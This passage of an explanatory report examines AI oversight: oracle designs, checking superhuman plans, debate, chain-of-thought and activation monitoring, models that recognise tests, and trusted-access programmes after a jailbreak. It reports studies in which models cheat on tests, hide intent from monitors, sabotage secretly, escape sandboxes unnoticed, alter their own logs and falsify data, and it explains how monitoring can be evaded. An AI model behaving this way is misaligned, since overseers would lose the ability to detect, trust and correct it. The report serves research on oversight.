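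LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, contrasts this with current assistants in *The Case for Scientist AI*, which argues that developers train assistants to please people and so teach them to "care" about the effects of their answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures to avoid this. The first is to convert the training text into statements that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The system treats a forger's claim that an approval is genuine as evidence about the forger, and estimates separately whether the approval is genuine. The second is to train the system only on a fixed collection of data and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer.

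The second measure addresses an old objection to oracles. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that an oracle could make questions easier to answer by changing the world, such as by making it simpler or more predictable. The system can't learn to do this from training that never uses the results of its own predictions. Later observations may be added to the data for a future version, but only as further facts to explain.

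The completed system would also have a guardrail that compares the estimated chance of harm if the system answers with the chance if it stays silent. The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If answering would raise the chance of a particular harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so the system would withhold the answer if the limit on the increase were 1.

The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

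P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. By their theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C, so if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, it would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false predictions, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards the harm. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. Developers would have to establish that both are small enough before the theorem could show that an actual predictor is safe.

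Much of the design is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion of training text must achieve but have no complete algorithm for it. They acknowledge that a predictor might hold knowledge that it can't express in words, which nobody could inspect. Their guarantee covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not unintentional errors or agents built from the predictor. The exclusion of agents matters a great deal for planning because a predictor doesn't choose actions, so other software has to suggest plans and use the predictor to estimate how each would turn out. If that software picks the plan most likely to succeed, it brings back the problems of misleading and power-seeking plans. Bengio and colleagues intend the software to be open to inspection, with the guardrail checking what it does.

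Since 2025 the published progress has been mostly theoretical. LawZero also lists experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence perfectly. The results may help show whether a model can tell that it is in training, but the experiments don't test the Scientist AI design. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's more modest immediate aim is to build a guardrail that it can attach to existing models.

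### A criminal's use of a harmless planner

These designs address misalignment, but most do little against misuse. A thief who wants to rob the pension fund can carry out the theft without an AI agent, so a tool that only recommends plans is enough. Armstrong acknowledges that owners could use an oracle destructively, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case for Scientist AI does not by itself cover deliberate misuse.

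A quantilizer could offer limited protection if its trusted distribution came from honest advisers. Nearly all of them would refuse an open request for a theft plan, and the quantilizer could make a helpful answer at most 1/q times as likely as it is among the advisers' answers. But the same advisers would answer a question that seemed to come from an auditor. MONA's overseers could also withhold approval from answers that help criminals, though this would amount to refusal training with a different reward.

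Scientist AI's guardrail could in principle withhold a plan because releasing it would probably lead to a theft. But the guardrail would need evidence about who was asking, which a well-disguised request doesn't provide. An owner who wanted the plan could also switch the guardrail off. The thief might not need to ask for a plan at all, because he could put one together from an honest predictor's estimates of which supplier the trustees trust most, whether the bank would query a payment of a given size, and how long the fund would take to notice the loss.

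## Checking plans that people could not have devised

Filters, monitors and overseers have to recognise the harm in a plan, and they may miss it if the planner is better at planning than they are. Suppose the pension fund's agent proposes 60 transactions over two years. Each has a sound explanation, but together they transfer the fund's reserves to a company the agent controls. The trustees could read the whole plan and still approve it, because to see the harm they would have to predict how the transactions interact with tax law, the bank's rules and each other.

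In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls such plans superhuman strategies and distinguishes two ways they can exceed human ability. People may be unable to think of a strategy in advance, and so cannot block it, but they may still recognise it when they see it. A trustee, for example, may spot a new kind of forgery that they would never have invented. People may also be unable to recognise a strategy as harmful while an AI system is carrying it out, which is much worse because watching doesn't help either. Carlsmith adds that an AI system could produce strategies of this second kind in some fields while still being no better than people in others.

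A reviewer who could recognise every harmful plan might still not see one in time. If the fund checks a random 10% of its agent's actions and a theft needs 50 of them, the chance that none of the 50 is checked is about 0.5%, but it rises to 59% if the theft needs only five. The agent could also finish before anyone reads the reports. Carlsmith considers these problems less fundamental than recognising the harm, since more computing power can make automated review faster and more complete.

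### When checking is easier than devising

Checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it, so many people hope that reviewers can check plans they could not have devised. For example, someone who could never find the factors of a 200-digit number can confirm them by multiplying. How far this advantage extends depends on whether there is a complete test that takes little effort to run.

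In a computer-checked proof, every step must follow a fixed rule, and a simple program confirms each step, so the check doesn't depend on the prover's ability or goals. People still have to check that the theorem matches what they meant, which can be difficult.

A reviewer can in principle test a chess move completely, but this usually takes a lot of computation. To confirm that a move wins by force, the reviewer needs a good answer to every possible reply. If the opponent has 30 legal replies each turn, a win in which they reply three times has 27,000 lines to check, and one in which they reply ten times has about 590 trillion. Finding the move is harder still, because the player must also search through their own alternatives. A good substitute for a complete test is to have the program play thousands of games and count its wins, which is why players trust moves they can't explain. A track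 record is weaker evidence about a planner that might behave well in small matters and cheat in a large one.

Neither kind of test is available for a ten-year political strategy. Nobody can list all the ways that rivals, courts and voters might respond. The strategy runs only once, its result arrives after a decade, and historians may then disagree about whether the strategy caused it. A reviewer can check that the budget adds up and that each step is legal. But to judge whether the strategy would end with one faction holding permanent emergency powers, the reviewer has to predict how people will behave, and the planner is better at that than the reviewer.

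A reviewer also needs only one flaw to reject a plan, but to approve it must judge that none of its likely consequences is unacceptable. If the planner's search favours plans that people will accept, as in Armstrong's argument about tools, the plans that reach the reviewer will be unusually likely to pass because of something the reviewer overlooks.

### Is any important plan checkable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Yudkowsky thinks that someone will eventually have to use a powerful AI system to stop others from building a destructive one, and argues that no plan for doing so is both powerful enough to work and simple enough for people to check first. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

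1. A plan with such large effects must draw on abilities the system has and people lack, or people could have carried out something similar already.
2. Its effects depend on parts of the world that the system understands better than its reviewers do.
3. Reviewers therefore cannot work out from the plan what will happen.
4. If the system has aims of its own, it can choose what to show them.

Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the Middle Ages. They could study every part and still not foresee that cold air would come out, because they would not know the physical laws the design relies on.

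Paul Christiano, who has worked on many of the methods described below, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this doesn't match experience in research and development, where checking is much easier than inventing in nearly every field. Medieval engineers could not have predicted what the air conditioner would do, but they could have built one and felt the cold air. Such experiments protect people only if a failed one does limited damage. A defender of Yudkowsky would say that a plan to reshape world politics can't be tested harmlessly, and that a deceptive planner could make sure the test went well.

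Christiano also rejects the idea that safety depends on one decisive act. AI systems could instead reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better safety research and convincing demonstrations of risk, and people could check these one at a time. Carlsmith similarly hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity but strong enough to improve its defences greatly, including its ability to check the next systems. Yudkowsky's argument concerns what people can see unaided, and reviewers who already had reliable AI help could see more.

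Yudkowsky's argument is convincing when people must accept or reject a single sweeping plan just by reading it, but it seems too strong as a claim about everything important. Software repairs, vaccines and proofs can be very important, and people have good ways to test them. Neither side has shown whether work of that kind would be enough.

### Aids to human review

The simplest aid is to break the plan into steps small enough to check. The planner states what each step needs, what it will change and why the next step follows. This catches hidden assumptions, but the reviewer must be very reliable. A reviewer who judges each of 40 steps correctly 99% of the time has only about a 67% chance of judging all 40 correctly, if the errors are independent. Checking individual steps can also miss harm that appears only when they are combined, as with the 60 transactions. The trustees would also need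 to review running totals, such as the share of the reserves each party controls after each step.

A second model can criticise the plan, or two models can debate it in front of a human judge. Debate is meant to expose lies, because a liar has to keep a false account consistent while an equally able opponent points to its weakest part. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. However, the debaters could support their answers with quotations from the story, and no text records what a proposed political strategy will lead to.

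Carlsmith, drawing on earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues, divides reviewers into trusted and untrusted. People can assume that a trusted reviewer, such as a person or a weak older model, is not scheming against them, but it may not be capable enough to see the harm in a plan. A copy of the planner is untrusted, because it might recognise a harmful plan and still approve it. Developers can test for this by planting plans they know to be harmful and checking whether the untrusted reviewer flags them. The test should catch a reviewer that colludes clumsily, but a much more capable one might tell planted plans from real ones, and Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted reviewers against superintelligent systems "an extremely dicey game".

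Simulation lets engineers test some plans instead of relying only on judgement. For example, they can run a planned change to the fund's payment software on a copy of the system and see whether money goes missing. Simulating a political strategy means simulating millions of people, and the result is only as good as the model of how they behave. A planner that searches for plans that succeed in the simulator may also find ones that work only because of the simulator's errors, such as a simulated bank that never telephones anyone.

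### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models of different strengths play oversight games against each other and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which then helped oversee a stronger one still, until the chain reached a system 400 points above the start. The estimates were 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when the task was to find a backdoor hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. For comparison, a chess player 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Games are a crude stand-in for reviewing real plans, but the same gap in general ability mattered far less in some tasks than in others.

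*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI study, found that a weak monitor was better at watching a strong agent when the monitor had more computing power to reason with. The study also suggested using a smaller model as the agent and having it reason for longer. Such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its longer reasoning is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. A pension fund might find it worth paying extra for a slower agent that its monitors can follow.

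### Reading the planner's reasoning

Besides the plan, a reviewer may be able to check the model's reasoning, because a model usually writes a chain of thought before it produces a complicated plan. That text may reveal a purpose that is hidden in the finished plan. The 60 transactions look like ordinary business, but the reasoning behind them might include a remark that the trustees must not notice who owns the company. Recognising that remark takes much less skill than analysing the transactions, and a monitor can do it before the plan is delivered.

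Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe monitoring a model's chain of thought as an opportunity for safety, but an imperfect and possibly fragile one. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o caught 95% of the main kinds of cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the actions.

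AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. To score it, OpenAI multiplies two rates:

score = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of innocent cases passed).

A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and passes 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI uses three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In the second, the monitor must identify which steps the model took. In the third, it must determine whether the result has a property such as cheating.

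OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, with Sol serving as the monitor. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. Comparing chains of thought of equal length closed the gap on several tests, but some of it remained. On one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a separate, respectable justification. In programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly said it was bypassing a restriction.

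Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though this isn't always reassuring. In one test, both models had instructions to smuggle confidential figures out in a document, and both did. The monitors did better on Astra because it hid the figures less well.

Monitors that read the reasoning still did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions, but the advantage depends on the harm. A monitor can often recognize the deletion of a database as harmful from the action alone, while deliberately poor work on a safety test, called sandbagging, can look exactly like an honest failure. Harmful planning can be of either kind. Calling the trustee would expose a forged approval, but a bad investment that benefits the agent's company may look like bad luck. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) similarly reports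 that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

### Why penalising bad thoughts can hide them

Penalising a model in training for reasoning about fraud can teach it to commit fraud without writing down its intent. Suppose honest work earns the pension agent a reward of 6 and fraud earns 10, and the developer subtracts 8 whenever a monitor finds fraudulent intent in the reasoning. If the agent writes down its intent, the monitor catches it 90% of the time, so fraud earns 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 on average, less than honest work. If the agent commits the same fraud without mentioning it, and the monitor catches it only 5% of the time, fraud earns 10 − 0.05 × 8 = 9.6. Training then favours hidden fraud over honest work, because the penalty depends on what the agent writes and the agent can avoid most of it by leaving out its intent.

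Baker and colleagues found that a mild penalty on suspicious reasoning reduced cheating at first, but with enough training the model went on cheating at a significant rate and stopped revealing its intent. This left the developer worse off, because the monitor flagged fewer problems and had lost its best evidence. The researchers therefore advised developers not to train strongly against what a model writes in its chain of thought, even if this means accepting some reasoning that is unfit to publish.

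That restraint may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. OpenAI measured how well models can shape their chain of thought on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. When asked to identify a historical figure while thinking about anything else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still gave the right answer. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, yet this control grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, and the company is still investigating why. The control doesn't show that a model is deceptive, but a deceptive model would need it.

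OpenAI also told models to complete a normal coding task while secretly sabotaging the company's systems. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning, particularly when the researchers gave it a step-by-step plan for the sabotage. The plan plausibly helped because a model that has to devise its own has more to work out in writing. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did considerably better, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. For now, chain-of-thought monitors should be especially good at catching elaborate planning, but they may miss a model that is carrying out someone else's plan.

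### Reading internal activity

A model's activations can contain traces of a thought that is missing from its written reasoning. Probes like those in Anthropic's misuse filters can look for these traces if they are trained to recognise deception instead of a forbidden subject. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained such a probe on an open model with simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested it on more realistic cases, including one in which a model concealed insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers.

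These figures are impressive, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not think such probes were yet a robust defence. Researchers could label the deceptive answers because the test scenarios were simple. Nobody has a collection of correctly labelled plans that are too subtle for people to understand. A probe may also respond to deception as a topic, so an AI assistant helping a fraud investigator could trigger it repeatedly without deceiving anyone. Training a model not to trigger the probe would create the same incentive as penalising its written thoughts, because the model could learn to represent the intent in a way the probe doesn't detect.

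OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. It says it will not let monitorability fall below some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It also concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

### The decline in monitorability

In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) warned that developers could become less able to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents. It drew on 25 interviews with experts in companies, government and research. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

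One of those properties is the need to write reasoning down at all. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技 [Ifeng Tech], 2026) reports the institute's estimates that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can do this much unwritten work could make a fairly complicated decision about the pension fund before a chain-of-thought monitor had anything to read. It doesn't follow that the model could plan a two-year fraud that way, because a competition problem is self-contained and a fraud requires new decisions whenever something changes.

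The institute also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, an unreleased one that the institute calls DERWENT, managed 32%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. Its developer's safeguards were turned off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

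Other developers report similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to Ifeng Tech. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. Some of its agents had tried to alter their own logs or weaken the monitoring of internal work, but they said so openly in their reasoning. The outside evaluator METR found no evidence that a model had successfully falsified its reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

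### Models that recognise tests

Most of the evidence that a planner is safe comes from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in actual use. In an AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws its evidence from pre-deployment testing, so the problem also affects the institute's results.

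As with an oracle's sampled answers, 1,000 tests without fraud would put a model's true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only if the model treated every test as real. If only 40 of the tests showed how the model behaves when unsuspecting, finding no fraud would rule out only rates above about 7%. The 96% figure doesn't justify discarding 96% of the results, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would otherwise. Testers need to know how often the suspicion changes what the model does.

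There is little evidence on how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. During automated audits, Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and had another model judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the judge found it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A model might behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

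Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had the same difficulty with Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, 41.1% of Astra's samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo also had only three days to test Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way.

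Testers could make their simulations more realistic, or watch models during real work, where a model that suspects it is being tested is usually wrong. OpenAI does some of both. It replays realistic internal tasks and compares the results with actual use. Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring at almost the same rate in each. This is evidence that the replays are realistic, but it can't show how Astra would respond to a rare opportunity that appears in neither.

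Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated, because Mythos 5 described its situation the same way while it was attacking real people. If the pension fund's agent forges an approval in a trial and explains that the trustees were obviously fictional, the fund should not give it access to real accounts.

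## Deciding who may use the strongest planners

Suppose 900 auditors and trainers, 80 novelists and 20 thieves all ask the same question about deceiving a pension fund's trustees. A filter can't separate the thieves from the others, but the developer can find out who is asking. If it vets everyone who applies and approves 720 of the professionals and one thief who deceives it, the share of thieves among the people who get an answer falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 721. The developer still turns away 180 professionals and all the novelists.

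Trusted access means giving verified users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. The main programmes cover hacking and biology rather than fraud.

### What verified users must show

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a three-tier system that the company introduced on 6 October 2026. Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then explain what security work they do and how they will use the model. For the higher tiers, they must also provide evidence of competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test, and attest that they run background checks on staff.

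| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | organisations | up to 75 | two weeks |
| Specialized Access | authorised tests of power grids or interbank transfer systems | organisations | up to 25 | none |

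Approved users face fewer filters, but some remain. Every tier prohibits uses such as extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. An organisation's own testing team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. This condition comes closest to separating an auditor from a thief, because only the auditor could get the trustees' permission to test the fund's defences. Anthropic must still rely on the applicant's word unless it checks with the system's owner.

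Logging lets Anthropic compare what people said they would do with what they did. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, though some customers are exempt. If it sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

Vetting a customer doesn't help if someone else uses the customer's account. The activist who attacked European political parties for a month used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Defense Access requires organisations to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key would stop working within a week. From 15 December 2026 it no longer allows long-lived keys.

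Anthropic also lets some people benefit from a model without using it directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested repair for a software flaw. The customer can't ask the model for an attack instead. This approach works because receiving a repair is much less dangerous than being able to converse with the model. It would not work for planning in general, where the result is the plan itself.

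### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first offered its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, by invitation. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the model would go to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

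Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June and that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

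Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing would have reached about one in a thousand of them.

A week later Anthropic released one model as two products. The public got Claude Fable 5, with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model, while a small group of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

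Because the underlying model was the same, this arrangement withheld help only on the subjects the filters covered. Someone planning to defraud a pension fund could use a planner as strong as the one a Glasswing partner had. In October Anthropic moved the members of Glasswing, which had begun by invitation, into Specialized Access, the top tier of a programme that takes applications.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and the release of Astra

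OpenAI started its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and aimed for a much larger group of users. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it preferred objective criteria and automated identity checks. It still restricted its most permissive models to vetted users, and warned that it might limit their use where it knew little about the user or purpose, such as through another company's platform.

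OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to one request changed with the user's access level. When someone asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, the ordinary model declined and offered defensive help. The version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration but declined to try it on a live system. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stronger checks, ran the demonstration on a live system.

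In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for authorised vulnerability research and security testing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The Blue version answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, answered 95%.

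Axios describes the Blue version as Sol without its system-level cyber filters. If so, removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, presumably because the model was still trained to refuse them. Blue users may have gained more on ordinary defensive work, which the figures don't measure. The comparison suggests that a trusted-access programme has to change the model's training as well as its filters to let users do advanced work.

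Because GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI released it in stages. The general release came on 3 September. Only a small group of testers initially received the most advanced cyber functions, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The company said it would widen access once it was confident that the model helped defenders with less potential for misuse. Astra also refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI has flagged.

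According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that limiting these functions would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems.

### Access for biologists

The biology programmes are more cautious and publish fewer numbers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and intended work. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons.

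Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to Mythos models with safeguards suited to professional research. The models' other safeguards, including those against hacking, stay in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's description does not give the number of participants.

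A good reason to be stricter in biology than in cybersecurity is that the owner of a computer network can authorise an attack on it and limit the damage, but nobody can authorise an outbreak. Even if an institution's biosafety committee approves an experiment, the model's answers could still help someone outside the laboratory. OpenAI's requirement that applicants be institutions excludes independent researchers, who can at least apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme.

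### The export restriction of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

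Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The law firm describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

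Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the cause more fully. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and all of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit demonstration.

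On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operating and defending critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

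Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

A government that hears of a jailbreak three days after a launch can't know how much it unlocks, so a short suspension could be justified while experts find out. But this order was a poor fit for the danger Anthropic describes. It barred honest foreign defenders, even though a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had fewer safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the finding was minor, but if older models could produce the same demonstration, suspending the new ones prevented little.

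Anthropic objected to the process as well as the decision. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first measure.

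### Open and stolen weights

Vetting works only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need an account, so the developer can't check who they are, log their requests or withdraw their access, and can't stop them from removing the other safeguards.

Restricting access to a private model protects the public only until open-weight models catch up. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Kimi had matched Mythos 5 on three of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

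The estimate depends on what evaluators measure. Kimi did not complete the institute's hardest range, so it had not caught up with GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months before Kimi's weights. Measuring from public release also leaves out the time a developer has a model to itself. Many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it.

Five months can still be valuable. Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had similar models, and those repairs continue to protect people afterwards. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws is now slower than finding them, so the benefit depends on how quickly people do that work. A pension fund could also use the time to introduce confirmation calls for large payments, but no general fix stops people from trusting a convincing stranger.

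Theft could end the delay immediately. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, someone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos, without the classifiers that protect the public version. The developer could not delete the stolen copy, even if it closed the thief's account. Running a model of this size takes a lot of hardware, so the most likely thieves are governments and large criminal groups, which are also the most important users for a vetting programme to exclude. OpenAI responded to Astra's abilities by tightening isolation during development and encrypting saved copies of the model.

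A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, and the copy may have none of the original's safeguards. Anthropic says people often do this with thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks should make such accounts harder to open, but the public can use Fable without the checks that Mythos requires.

Companies can also try to restrict access by location. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that users can disguise where they are and that lists of sanctioned countries don't match the real threats very well. It also warns that monitoring gets harder as a staged release reaches more people.

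### A private advantage

From early April until 9 June 2026, Anthropic let only selected organisations use one of its general-purpose models, about 50 at first and later about 200, and limited them to defensive security work. Its choice of partners was sensible for that purpose, since a flaw in widely used software endangers everyone who runs it, but the choice also favoured organisations that were already large.

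When only approved organisations can use a model for cybersecurity, outsiders still share much of the benefit. For example, when Microsoft repairs a flaw, its customers receive the repair, including those that compete with Microsoft's partners. But a better plan for winning a lawsuit, a takeover or an election mostly benefits whoever has it. If a developer restricted access to its strongest general planner in the same way, the approved organisations could outmanoeuvre everyone else for as long as the restriction lasted. Releasing a filtered version to the public, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, avoids most of this problem because only the hazardous subjects remain restricted.

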